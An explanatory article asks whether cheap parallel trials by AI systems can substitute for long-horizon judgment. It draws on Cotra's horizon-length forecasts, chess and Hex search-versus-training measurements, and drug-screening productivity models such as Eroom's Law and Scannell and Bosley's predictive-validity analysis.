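# Cheap parallel trial and search as a substitute for long-horizon judgment

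## The argument that many quick trials can replace foresight

Long-horizon judgment, or foresight, is the ability to choose well now when the result won't be known until much later. A drug company relies on foresight when it commits ten years of work to one molecule, and so does a founder who turns down an early offer for her company. The alternative is search, which means making many trials, in parallel or in quick succession, and keeping the best. A trial can be any attempt, experiment or candidate whose outcome someone observes.

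Economists weighed many trials against foresight long before modern AI. In a 1961 paper on parallel research and development, Richard Nelson examined when a sponsor who cannot tell which of several designs will prove best should pay for more than one at once. He concluded that this is worthwhile when early work on each design costs little compared with the finished system and reveals a lot about which one to keep.

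The AI version of the idea starts from the observation that AI systems have generally done better on short tasks than on long ones. Some people argue that AI could transform science and the economy even if it is good only at short tasks, because fast, cheap labor could run enormous numbers of quick trials where people now rely on foresight. One could instead conclude that AI systems will not change the economy very much until they acquire foresight. Much of the vocabulary for this dispute comes from a forecast of the cost of training an AI.

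### Effective horizon length

Ajeya Cotra, in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), tried to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), a model whose effect on the world would rival that of the Industrial Revolution. She wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, and labelled it a work in progress.

Training a neural network means changing its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behavior, in small steps, guided by some signal of whether each change helped. For a model that predicts the next word of a text, the signal is immediate because each guess can be compared with the real word. A model that runs a company might act for a year before anyone could tell whether it was doing better than a slightly different model would have done. Cotra's effective horizon length measures this difference. It is the average amount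 of data needed to judge, at a chosen level of certainty, "whether a perturbation to the model improves performance or worsens performance" (quoted from her report in AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*). Delayed feedback, noisy feedback, and rare situations that matter a great deal all lengthen it.

The unit is the subjective second, the time a model takes to get through as much data as a person would in one second. For a language model that is three or four words, according to a summary of the report by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Cotra's formula for the cost of training is

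$$\text{training computation} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

where $F$ is the number of arithmetic operations the model performs per subjective second, $H$ is the effective horizon length, and $KP^{\alpha}$ is the number of horizon-length stretches of experience that a model with $P$ parameters needs. She put $\alpha$ at about 0.8. $H$ is a plain multiplier, so a horizon a thousand times longer makes training a thousand times more expensive. Her own worked example is a model that picks up an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person. With a horizon of one hour, about 3 billion parameters and $10^{11}$ operations per subjective second, training comes to roughly $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, or $200 million at the prices she assumed.

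Cotra thought $H$ for a transformative model could plausibly be anything from one subjective second to several years, and called it her biggest source of uncertainty. She split the possibilities into three ranges and gave each a probability.

| Horizon | Range in subjective time | Median | Median training computation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 1,000 seconds (17 minutes) | 32 seconds | $10^{31}$ operations | 20% |
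| Medium | 1,000 seconds to 1,000,000 seconds (12 days) | 8.8 hours | $3 \times 10^{34}$ operations | 30% |
| Long | 1,000,000 seconds to 1,000,000,000 seconds (32 years) | 1 year | $10^{38}$ operations | 15% |

(The report gives 8.8 hours as the bottom of the long range, which looks like a slip, since 8.8 hours is the median of the medium range and Cotra writes that all three ranges span the same factor of 1,000. Epoch AI's summary gives 1,000,000 seconds.) The remaining 35% went to other ways of estimating the requirement and to the chance that all of them fall short. The long median requires ten million times as much computation as the short one, so it matters a great deal whether short-horizon skill would suffice.

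Cotra based her case for long horizons on how efficiently models learn. She argued that a model could probably transform the economy on its own only if it learned new skills about as efficiently as a person does, and standard training methods are nowhere near that. The program AlphaStar went through 400,000 subjective years of StarCraft, a strategy game in which people reach professional level after a few years. Training would therefore have to find a model with a better learning procedure of its own. Evolution found such procedures by comparing whole lives, in generations that lasted months or years, and it might take a similar amount of subjective time to tell which of two similar models learns better. This is more an analogy than a measurement, and Cotra called it a "naive" default.

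Cotra also gave a long list of reasons why the horizon could turn out shorter. Human overseers can immediately reward behavior that they expect to be useful later, as parents do when children brush their teeth. A model can learn short steps of reasoning and chain them into a long argument. OpenAI's bot for the game Dota played strongly with a horizon of about 2 minutes, although a match lasts about 20, because its excellent close combat made up for mediocre whole-match strategy. Cotra added that some valuable work already comes in short episodes, such as a venture capitalist's decision whether to back a company. This example is weaker than the others because Cotra defines the horizon by the wait for feedback. The decision may take days, but the return on the investment takes years to show.

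The net effect of these considerations depends on quantities that nobody had measured. In one of her toy models, a fraction $q$ of the training data goes to the shortest timescale, the same fraction of what is left goes to the next shortest, and so on up to 32 years. The effective horizon is 4.4 years if $q = 0.2$ and 15 minutes if $q = 0.8$.

Opinion has since shifted toward short-horizon training. Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) moved her forecast to an earlier date, partly because she had come to see more potential in such training. In *AI Timelines*, a written discussion among forecasters, a participant named Daniel also disagrees with her 2020 view on this point. He expects a large amount of short-horizon training plus a little long-horizon training to work, maybe after a few years of tinkering.

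Short-horizon training could suffice in two ways. Models might learn to plan far ahead without much direct experience of long projects, or they might transform the economy without ever learning to plan far ahead. Search has to replace foresight only in the second case.

### METR's time horizon

METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, uses the similar term "time horizon" for the length of task that a finished model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Cotra's effective horizon is instead the amount of experience it takes during training to learn whether a change helped. A model might train almost entirely on next-word prediction and short coding exercises, with an effective horizon of seconds or minutes, and then complete tasks that take a programmer a day.

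A model trained on short tasks may be able to finish much longer ones. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 look back at Cotra's report, overlooks this when it uses METR's results to test her ranges. It argues that the "seconds" version must be wrong because AI systems already do most tasks that take people seconds, and have reached tasks of several hours, but are still short of AGI (artificial general intelligence). If short-horizon training produced those systems, METR's results support the short-horizon hypothesis, at least in the area METR tested. The post makes a stronger case that the report's headline date was about twenty years too late, mainly because training methods improved by about 200% a year where Cotra had assumed 30%.

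According to AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, METR found that people usually do better on a hard task when they have more time, while an AI working beyond its time horizon reaches a plateau. If extra effort doesn't improve the result, cheap labor is worth little. But that finding is from early 2025, and it concerns an AI working longer on its own, not many fresh attempts with an outside test to choose among them. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives some reason to think the outside test matters a great deal. It estimates that the 50% time horizon is about 20 times longer on a class of easily verified software tasks than on METR's suite. This is the estimate of one person, who had expected a factor of 4 and thinks the true factor could be well over 100.

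### What the argument assumes

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman distinguished work that others can judge on its merits, such as a bridge design or a piece of software, from work such as a company's strategy, which nobody can assess with confidence until it has played out. They expected AI to excel at the first kind but to have no strong advantage in long-term strategy, where they thought superior intelligence would help little because the world is too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead. This supports the case for trials, because search has less to replace if foresight is weak. But it also weakens the case, because a strategy that worked once in a chaotic world may well fail the next time.

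Barak and Edelman imagined human leaders with AI engineers. The more ambitious claim, that quick trials can do the strategist's job as well, needs all of the following:

1. AI labor is cheap and fast enough to make very many trials.
2. Someone can recast the long problem as many short trials.
3. A check (a test suite, an assay, a metric, a market) picks out the winner.
4. The trial that wins on the check also does well on the real goal.
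5. The failures are affordable.

An early version of the argument, posted on a forum, used hiring as its example. An AI chief executive might be bad at judging any one candidate and still build a good staff, because it can watch a hire fail, fire that person and take on someone better. This works if bad hires can be spotted early and do limited damage. If it takes six months to tell whether a hire is bad, the AI can try only 20 people in succession for one post in ten years, however fast it thinks. A bad hire could also drive off the company's best customers before the AI finds out.

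The optimists have a fair point that people often handle a long project as a series of shorter ones. AI Futures Project describes Mark Zuckerberg building Facebook over twenty years one stage at a time (write the website, raise money, hire people), with perhaps a vague sketch of the overall direction. Astral Codex Ten adds that the average employee may well stay at an AI company for less than a year, so a succession of people with short horizons can evidently do valuable work. But both examples are incomplete. A new employee inherits a project that someone else thought worth starting, along with colleagues who remember why.

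A related view in the same forums is that much of what looks like long-horizon thinking is short-horizon thinking about a distant question, in which one reasons for a while, writes down a plan, finds the flaw and revises. An AI with only short-horizon skills could do all that. It is much less clear whether it could also form new concepts or come to understand a field deeply by the same small steps, and people who hold this view tend to concede this.

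This approach depends heavily on the check, which has to turn a distant goal into something measurable today. In the discussion under Barak and Edelman's essay, one participant sketched how a firm might do this if it wanted to maximize its profit ten years from now. Its leaders set a direction, and each new feature must then promise to improve a simple metric, such as website delay or advertisement clicks. One AI writes the code and another tests it, each trained for its own objective, and the firm deploys the feature and looks at the metric. Another participant was less sure how far this would work, comparing the managers to laypeople and the AIs to senior engineers who care only about looking good that same day. People normally come to trust experts, this participant argued, by seeing over a long time how their advice turns out. When a check is imperfect, running more trials also gives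 bad results more chances to pass it.

The firm in this sketch still relies on foresight, because somebody decided that fast pages would lead to profit in ten years. There are similar disputes about the other premises, such as whether masses of cheap "junior" AI labor would speed up research that depends on a few very expensive experiments, or what to do when a failure is irreversible.

### The arithmetic of repeated trials

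Suppose each trial succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the rest. All $N$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^N$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

Papers on AI use "coverage" to mean the chance that at least one of many trials succeeds, whether or not anyone can tell which one did. If each independent trial has a probability $p$ = 1% of success, a hundred trials give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 299 give 95%. For small $p$, reaching 95% takes about $3/p$ trials, so even very poor odds look manageable if trials are cheap enough. At odds of one in a million, about three million trials give a 95% chance.

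Independence is a big assumption, because attempts by copies of one model are likely to share blind spots. For example, an AI might have a 2% chance per attempt of solving each problem in one half of a set and, because of a blind spot, no chance of solving any in the other half. Its average success rate would still be 1%, but 299 attempts at each problem would solve just under 50% of them, and more attempts could never raise that above 50%.

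If each trial succeeds with probability $p$ and costs $c$, the first success takes $1/p$ trials on average, at an expected cost of $c/p$. Judgment that triples $p$ therefore saves as much as cutting the cost of a trial to a third. If AI made trials a hundred times cheaper, each success would cost less than it would with an expert who succeeds ten times as often but pays the original cost per trial. But $c$ has to include every cost of a trial, including materials, computing time, checking the result, and any damage. If labor is a fifth of $c$, making it free only lowers the cost of a trial to $0.8c$, and an expert who raises $p$ by a quarter achieves the same cost per success.

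Often there is no clear line between success and failure, and the aim is simply to get the best result available. If results follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the best of $N$ independent draws lies above the average by the following amounts, in standard deviations:

| Number of draws | Expected best |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 |

The gains from more draws shrink quickly. The first thousand draws yield an expected gain of 3.24 standard deviations, and the next 999,000 add another 1.62. Judgment helps much more here than in the cost formula. If an expert's 100 candidates are better on average by one standard deviation, with the same spread, her best is expected to reach 3.51, and someone drawing without her help would need roughly 2,600 candidates to match it. Extra draws help more when the distribution has fatter tails, because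 the rare best results can be enormous. All these figures assume a check that ranks the candidates correctly.

### When prediction saves trials

The formulas take $p$ as given, but in practice it depends on whether the results of earlier trials help predict those of later ones. In *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, a draft note on AI and innovation, the economist Tom Cunningham represents the possible choices as points on a landscape, where the height of each point is unknown until somebody tries it. He describes three kinds of landscape.

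In a random landscape, the result at each point is independent of the others. Intelligence therefore helps only with keeping track of which points one has already tried, and success otherwise depends only on the number of trials. Cunningham's examples include discovering new species and mapping a genome. He also lists plant breeding by simple selection, which is an odd fit because selection works only if offspring resemble their parents, so the results are related.

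A rugged landscape looks like the path of a random walk, in which nearby points have similar heights. The best guess at the height of an untried point between two tried ones lies on the straight line that joins them, and knowing the heights of points farther away does not improve it. Some judgment therefore helps, but a simple rule can supply it. A searcher can still settle on a local peak and never find a higher one farther away.

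In a regular landscape, an underlying pattern connects the whole, so observations in one part support predictions about distant parts. Cunningham puts protein folding and the discovery of candidate drugs in this category. Such a pattern can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. For example, a design with ten on/off switches has 1,024 combinations. If the effects of the switches simply add up and measurements are exact, 11 trials (one with everything off, then one with each switch on by itself) are enough to predict all the others. If each combination's result is instead independent of the others, finding the best one for certain takes all 1,024 trials.

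Cunningham concludes that AI should help a great deal on regular landscapes and hardly at all on random ones, where the physical capacity to test ideas is the limit. Proponents of quick trials would reply that AI can carry out tests as well as predict their results. That is a good reply when the test is itself a computation, such as running a program, but testing a crop in a field still takes a growing season.

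## Chess and other board games: trading search for trained judgment

In a board game, testing an idea takes only computation. A chess program can try a move on a simulated board, follow it for ten moves and take it all back, so a bad trial uses only a little electricity and harms nobody. The rules determine every position and who won, so the simulation is exact, and checking the final result takes almost no computation and is never wrong. This makes games about the most favorable case for replacing foresight with trials. Researchers have also measured game programs for decades, so we can estimate how much search it takes to match a given amount of judgment.

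### How a program combines search with evaluation

A chess position has roughly 30 legal moves, and the opponent has roughly 30 replies to each. Looking one move ahead for each side therefore means examining 900 positions. Three moves each means 729 million, and a whole game of 40 moves each has something like $10^{118}$ possible continuations. No computer can follow them all, so a traditional program does this:

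1. It builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position, down to some depth.
2. At the end of each line, it applies an evaluation function, which estimates from the position alone how the game is likely to turn out.
3. It works backward through the tree, assuming that each side picks the move that is best for itself, and plays the move that comes out ahead.

For example, suppose the opponent has two replies to move A, and the evaluation function gives the program a 60% chance of winning after one and 30% after the other. The replies to move B leave it with 50% and 45%. A good opponent would answer A with the reply that leaves 30%, so B is the better move. Programmers call this procedure minimax. A refinement called alpha-beta pruning avoids much of the computation. If the program examines B first and then finds the 30% reply to A, it can skip any remaining replies to A, because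 A is already worse than B. The program can skip more replies if it looks at good moves early, so some judgment about which moves look promising reduces the computation needed for the search.

The evaluation function estimates how the game will go beyond the positions the search can reach. An exposed king may not lead to a loss until long after the last position in the tree, but a program whose evaluation function marks down exposed kings can still avoid the danger. Each line in the tree is a trial, and the program scores it with the evaluation function. The score is a proxy, meaning a quick measurement used in place of the slow outcome that matters.

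People used to write these proxies by hand. Stockfish, which won the 2016 computer chess championship, evaluated positions by adding up weighted features such as material, pawn structure and king safety (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). DeepMind's AlphaZero, presented in the same paper, instead learned its evaluation by playing against itself.

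AlphaZero's neural network takes in a position and produces a probability $p$ for each move and an estimate $v$ of the final result. The program then runs many simulations. Each one follows a path down the tree, favoring moves that the network rates highly and that earlier simulations have seldom tried, and ends with the network's estimate for a new position. AlphaZero averages these estimates and, in a match, plays the move it has visited most. During training it ran 800 simulations per move and adjusted the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce

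$$(z-v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $z$ is the actual result of the game (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss) and $\pi$ records how the search distributed its visits among the moves. The first term trains the network to predict results, and the second trains it to prefer at once the moves that the search preferred after 800 simulations. The last term keeps the parameters small. A better network then makes the next search better.

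AlphaZero therefore learned its judgment from a huge number of trials. It played 44 million training games of chess in nine hours, on thousands of specialized chips. If a game lasts about 100 moves, counting both sides, that is 3.5 trillion simulations, or about 800 per move. AlphaZero took 40 milliseconds per move, so such a game lasted four seconds. The outcome of even an early move was known within seconds, which makes foresight unusually easy to train.

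Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging also protects the program from errors in its own evaluations. Minimax passes the largest error in the tree to the top, because it picks the move with the best score even when that score is wrong. Averaging over many positions tends to cancel these errors. Few projects outside games have thousands of evaluated alternatives to average over.

### The exchange rate in Hex

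Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much search it takes to make up for less training. Jones trained AlphaZero-style programs with networks of various sizes to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 cells. In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones rated the programs on the Elo scale, on which a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91%, counting a draw as half a win.

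All the programs used search trees of 64 positions per move during training. Jones then varied the tree size during play, and larger trees made the same network considerably stronger. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which reanalyzes some of these data, points out that these gains come entirely from search during play, because the training search was fixed.

On the 9×9 board, a program with ten times as much training could reach the same strength with about one fifteenth of the search. Put the other way, a tenfold cut in training takes about 15 times as much search to make good. The relationship is a straight line on logarithmic scales, so for a given strength

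$$S \propto T^{-1.2}$$

approximately, where $S$ is the computation spent on search during play and $T$ is the computation spent on training. A hundredfold cut in training would take about 225 times as much search.

Replacing training with search saves compute overall only if the program plays few enough games, because training happens once and search happens at every move. Suppose that training a program takes as much compute as its search in a million games. Cutting the training by a factor of ten saves the compute of 900,000 games, but each game then needs 15 times as much search. The saving is gone after about 64,000 games. Search is therefore a good substitute for trained judgment only when that judgment is needed occasionally.

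The rate stops applying once a program examines only a single position, because it has no search left to give up. It also can't hold at every level of strength, because strength starts at random play and eventually plateaus as training continues. The rate comes from one game on a small board. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that strength also rises predictably with training in Connect Four and Pentago, but it relies on Jones for the trade between training and search. Jones's programs also used search throughout their training, so both sides of the trade include search.

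### Deep Blue, Stockfish and AlphaZero

The famous chess programs differ enormously in how much they search:

| Player | Positions examined per second | Source of the evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Human champion | about 2 | experience |
| Deep Blue (1997) | 126 to 200 million | handwritten |
| Stockfish (2018 match) | 60 million | handwritten |
| AlphaZero (2018 match) | 60,000 | self-play |

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) compares its 200 million positions a second with about two for Kasparov. Slides on its hardware from the chip conference Hot Chips also give an average of 200 million, although the average in the match itself was about 126 million. Even at that rate, Deep Blue examined some 60 million times as many positions as Kasparov. It is the best example of quantity making up for weaker judgment, but it also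 used plenty of judgment borrowed from human players. According to the slides, its designers aimed to build in every evaluation term they could find in chess books.

AlphaZero relied much more on trained judgment and much less on search. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports its later and more careful match against Stockfish. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest, while examining a thousandth as many positions per second. It still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, and so with about a ten-thousandth of the positions. Stockfish came out ahead only when it had 30 times as much time as AlphaZero, according to Chess.com's report *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*. The two programs would therefore have been level when Stockfish examined between 10,000 and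 30,000 positions for each one AlphaZero examined.

That ratio overstates the saving, because each position took AlphaZero far more computation to evaluate. Both programs ran on 44 processor cores, but AlphaZero also had four of Google's chips for neural networks. Designers of any such program must divide limited computation between better evaluation and deeper search. *Rapfi* (2025), a paper on a program for the five-in-a-row game Gomoku, describes this trade-off and aims to find the best balance.

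### Grandmaster-level chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, removed search from play almost completely. They took 10 million human games from the chess site Lichess and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds scoring each legal move in every position. They then trained transformers, the neural networks behind language models, to predict those scores. To choose a move, the program scores each legal move once and plays the one with the highest predicted score.

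The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 over 174 games of blitz (fast chess) against people on Lichess. Its rating against other programs was only 2299. Part of the gap may arise because people rarely play programs on Lichess, so the two groups' ratings may not be comparable. People also tend to resign lost positions that a program would play on. But the chess masters who looked at the games found that most losses to programs resulted from one tactical blunder, the kind of mistake that a short search catches.

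The network also had trouble finishing games when several moves all looked certain to win, because it could switch from one plan to another without ever completing the win. Ruoss and colleagues therefore added a rule for positions where the five best moves all had a predicted chance of winning above 99%. If Stockfish's evaluation agreed, the program played Stockfish's move. The rating therefore reflects occasional help from a chess engine that searches. The network also couldn't detect when a position was about to occur for the third time, which makes the game a draw, because its input was only the current board. It was weaker from unfamiliar starting positions too. In Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back row, the smallest network's rating against programs fell from 2054 to 1539.

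The network still depended on search, which Stockfish had done before the game started to produce the training data. A single copy of Stockfish would have taken about 24 years to compute the 15.3 billion scores in that data. The network learned to reproduce those scores imperfectly. Ruoss and colleagues note that a network trained this way is unlikely to become much stronger than the program that supplied its data.

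They also ran a tournament in which AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same ideas, played with and without search. Each program kept the same network throughout, so the comparison within a row is fairly clean:

| Program | Network picks a move directly | Network scores the position after each legal move | Search with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
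| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Even a modest search added more than 400 rating points to the better of the two searchless versions. Leela's network without search came within about 50 points of AlphaZero with search, which suggests that better judgment can replace several hundred simulations. But the two systems' networks differ in too many ways for this comparison to show how much search a given improvement in judgment replaces. On the same scale, the largest transformer was rated 2299, and Stockfish, with 1.5 seconds per move, was rated 2935.

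### Measurements from 2026

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) measured the effect of search alone by keeping one network and one opponent fixed while raising the search from 200 to 1,600 visits per move (a visit is one simulation). The program's match score rose from 31.8% to 74.8%, which by the Elo formula is a gain of about 320 points, or a little over 100 for each doubling. The comparison doesn't show how much extra training would have achieved the same gain, so it can't be used to check Jones's factor of 15. The project also had to balance search against the number of games during training, because a bigger search improves each recorded move but leaves time for fewer games. After trying several ways of searching less on some moves, its developers chose to use the same search limit for every recorded move and raise it in stages.

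For language models, the closest equivalent is computation used while answering a question. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, writes in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that models that reason at length before answering did as well on certain science and mathematics benchmarks as models of similar scale with ten times the training computation. That resembles Jones's result, but calculating an exchange rate between training and answering would also require knowing how much extra computation went into the answers. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) combines the computation used for training and for repeated attempts in one formula. If developers know they will sample many answers, the best choice under the formula is a smaller model trained on much more text per parameter than usual,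 because a smaller model uses less computation per attempt.

The leading chess programs still combine search with trained judgment. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, on a computer-only scale that isn't comparable with Lichess ratings. Leela searches with a large neural network. Stockfish still relies on alpha-beta search, but its developers have added a small, fast neural network to its evaluation of positions, as *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes. One reason to combine the two is that each further gain from search or training alone requires multiplying the computation again.

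Games therefore support the argument for quick trials only in a limited form. More search can make up for weaker judgment, at a rate researchers can measure, when an exact simulator is available. AlphaZero used the complete rules of chess to generate every position in its search and to score every finished game. A company choosing a ten-year strategy has no comparable simulator of its market.

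## Drug screening: millions of cheap tests before a slow and costly one

A drug company also tries huge numbers of candidates and keeps the best, but it has no exact simulator. It can only find out for certain whether a drug helps patients by giving it to them, which takes years and can hurt them. Companies therefore do most of their searching with quick tests on proteins, cells and animals, as proxies for the effect on people.

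### From target to approved drug

Drug discovery usually starts with a target, most often a protein that researchers believe contributes to a disease. In high-throughput screening, robots put a little of the protein into thousands of tiny wells, add a different compound to each, and measure whether the compound affects the protein. A large company may have a library of a million compounds or more. The few that affect the protein are called hits. In lead optimization, chemists make and test hundreds or thousands of variants of the hits, looking for one that is potent, safe and easy for the body to absorb. Researchers then test the best variants in animals.

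Clinical trials have three phases. In phase I, doctors give the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, mainly to check that it is safe. Phase II is the first real test of whether the drug works against the disease, usually in up to a few hundred patients. Phase III compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients.

Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly estimated what each stage costs a large firm in *How to improve R&D productivity* (2010):

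| Stage | Projects needed per approved drug | Cost per project | Time | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening for hits | 24.3 | $1 million | 1 year | 80% |
| From hit to lead | 19.4 | $2.5 million | 1.5 years | 75% |
| Lead optimization | 14.6 | $10 million | 2 years | 85% |
| Animal and other preclinical tests | 12.4 | $5 million | 1 year | 69% |
| Phase I | 8.6 | $15 million | 1.5 years | 54% |
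| Phase II | 4.6 | $40 million | 2.5 years | 34% |
| Phase III | 1.6 | $150 million | 2.5 years | 70% |
| Regulator's review | 1.1 | $40 million | 1.5 years | 91% |

The spending adds up to $873 million per approved drug, and a project that goes through every stage takes 13.5 years. The cost of tying up money for that long roughly doubles the total. These estimates are old, but the odds still look about right. The last four percentages multiply to a 12% chance of approval for a drug entering phase I. The IQVIA Institute's *Global Biopharma R&D Boasts Increased Funding, Productivity and Product Launches in 2023* gives a figure of 10.8% for a similar composite rate, the highest since 2018.

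If screening a million compounds costs $1 million, each test costs about a dollar, and testing one drug in phase III costs as much as 150 million of those tests. Companies started almost 49,000 clinical trials in the ten years to 2023, according to industry figures on the website of ITIF, a technology policy institute. A large screening operation can test that many compounds in a few days.

Failures also do much more harm in patients than in screening. A useless compound in a well wastes about a dollar. In August 2025, Schrödinger, which designs drugs by computer simulation, halted development of its drug SGR-2921 after two treatment-related deaths, according to a survey by the software vendor IntuitionLabs.

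Making the search cheaper saves little directly. Screening for hits costs about $24 million per approved drug, which is less than 3% of the total. Even if everything before the animal tests were free and instantaneous, an approved drug would still cost $654 million and take nine years. A bigger search could save much more if it found drugs that failed less often in clinical trials.

### Cheaper screening and more expensive drugs

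The industry made that bet for decades. Jack Scannell, a drug industry analyst, and three colleagues described the result in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012). The number of compounds a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold through the 1980s and 1990s. Testing a library of compounds against a protein became ten times cheaper after the mid-1990s, and DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster after the 1970s.

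Over roughly the same period, drug research became far less productive. Scannell writes in a later essay for the OECD that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, halving about every nine years. Scannell and his colleagues named this trend Eroom's Law, spelling "Moore" backwards because Moore's Law describes the steady improvement of computer chips.

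"Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency" offered four explanations in 2012. First, old drugs set a rising standard for new ones. A new cholesterol drug, for example, has to improve on very good ones that now cost pennies. The paper called this the "better than the Beatles" problem. Second, regulators had become more cautious after each safety scandal and had rarely relaxed afterwards. Third, companies had tended to add money and staff to research without getting much in return. Fourth, the industry had overestimated how much it would gain from testing more molecules.

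### What a better screen is worth

Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, turned this last explanation into a mathematical model. It relies on predictive validity, the correlation $r$ between candidates' test scores and the outcome that matters, here how well the drugs work in people. The value of $r$ is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for a useless one.

A simple version shows how validity compares with volume. Measure each compound's screening score $S$ and its eventual benefit to patients $B$ in standard deviations from the library's average. If the relationship is linear,

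$$B = rS + e,$$

where $e$ is everything about the benefit that the screen misses, and averages zero at every score. A company that picks the compound with the highest score out of $N$ can then expect a benefit of

$$r \times M_N,$$

where $M_N$ is the expected best of $N$ draws from a normal distribution (3.24 for a thousand draws and 4.86 for a million). With $r = 0.4$, the best of 1,000 compounds has an expected benefit of 0.4 × 3.24 = 1.30. Screening a million compounds instead raises that to 0.4 × 4.86 = 1.94. Staying at 1,000 compounds and raising $r$ to 0.6 gives 0.6 × 3.24, which is also 1.94. A thousand times as many tests are therefore worth exactly as much as an improvement in the correlation from 0.4 to 0.6.

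The formula assumes that scores follow a normal distribution and that the linear relationship between score and benefit holds even for the most extreme scores. The second assumption probably overstates the value of large screens. The top scorer among a million compounds may be one that glows and produces a false signal, and a larger library is more likely to contain such a compound. But companies take several hits forward and use later tests to sort them out, so a single misleading score does less harm than it does in the formula.

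Scannell and Bosley asked what fraction of the compounds that pass a test would succeed in people. Suppose that 1 compound in 100 would succeed, and that a company keeps only the top thousandth of scores. In their model, about 14% of the compounds it keeps will succeed if the correlation $r$ is 0.4. If the company screens ten times as many compounds and keeps the top ten-thousandth, about 21% will succeed. Raising $r$ to 0.5 without any extra screening gives about 23%. Across much of the range they examined, raising the correlation by 0.1 often helped more than running ten times as many tests, and sometimes more than running a hundred times as many.

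Screening more candidates helps least when the test is poor. With $r = 0.1$, keeping the top millionth instead of the top thousandth raises the success rate only from about 2.3% to 3.3%. Adding tests in series doesn't fully solve the problem either. In one of Scannell and Bosley's examples, a single test with a correlation of 0.9 finds one good candidate for every 14 screened, while three tests in a row with correlations of 0.6 find one for every 70 and still let through a larger share of bad candidates. A second test can even make the selection worse if its results mostly match the first test's and have little connection to the real outcome.

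### Why the tests may have become worse

Scannell and Bosley suggest that good tests fall out of use once they have led to good drugs. Researchers who had a reliable model of stomach acid secretion used it to find safe and effective drugs. Those drugs eventually became cheap generics, so companies had little reason to use the model again. Poor models of other diseases yielded few good drugs, so researchers kept using those models for lack of better ones. On this account, the average validity of the tests in use fell while their speed rose, and even a small drop in validity could have cancelled out the gains in speed.

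*Predictive validity in drug discovery* (Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, 2022) compares two eras of research on antibacterial drugs. In the 1930s, researchers tested a few hundred compounds in infected animals. Around 2000, companies tested about 10 million against isolated bacterial proteins, but the earlier screens were more productive. To cure an infected animal, a drug had to get through the body and into the bacteria, which the protein tests didn't measure. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because the researchers of the 1930s could find the easiest drugs first.

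A better test made the search for hepatitis C drugs possible. Developing drugs that attack the virus directly was impractical until researchers created replicons, pieces of viral RNA that copy themselves reliably in cultured cells. Companies could then use replicons to screen and refine drugs. Screening volume mattered here too, but only once the test was good enough.

The choice of target is often wrong before screening starts, and faster screening can't correct that. *Managing risks in drug discovery* collects companies' attempts to reproduce the published findings behind their targets. One company found major discrepancies in more than two thirds of 57 projects, which led it to stop work on them, and another could reproduce only 6 of 53 landmark cancer studies. Animal results also carry over to people unreliably, which faster screening can't fix. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development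 through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* reports that only about a third of highly cited animal research carried over in randomized trials, and that there was no evidence that animal research on stroke did.

Stricter regulation and better existing drugs are serious rival explanations for the hundredfold decline. Both also fit Scannell and Bosley's model, because they raise the standard a new drug must meet, which makes good candidates rarer. Regulation also makes clinical trials larger and slower, however good the screen is. The model shows that a fall in validity could have been big enough to matter, but nobody has measured how far validity fell or how much of the decline each cause explains. Approvals have risen since about 2010, which Scannell and colleagues attribute partly to a focus on diseases with simple genetic causes, where laboratory models are more faithful. But US regulators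 also opened faster routes to approval for serious diseases in the same period, so the recovery fits the regulatory explanation too.

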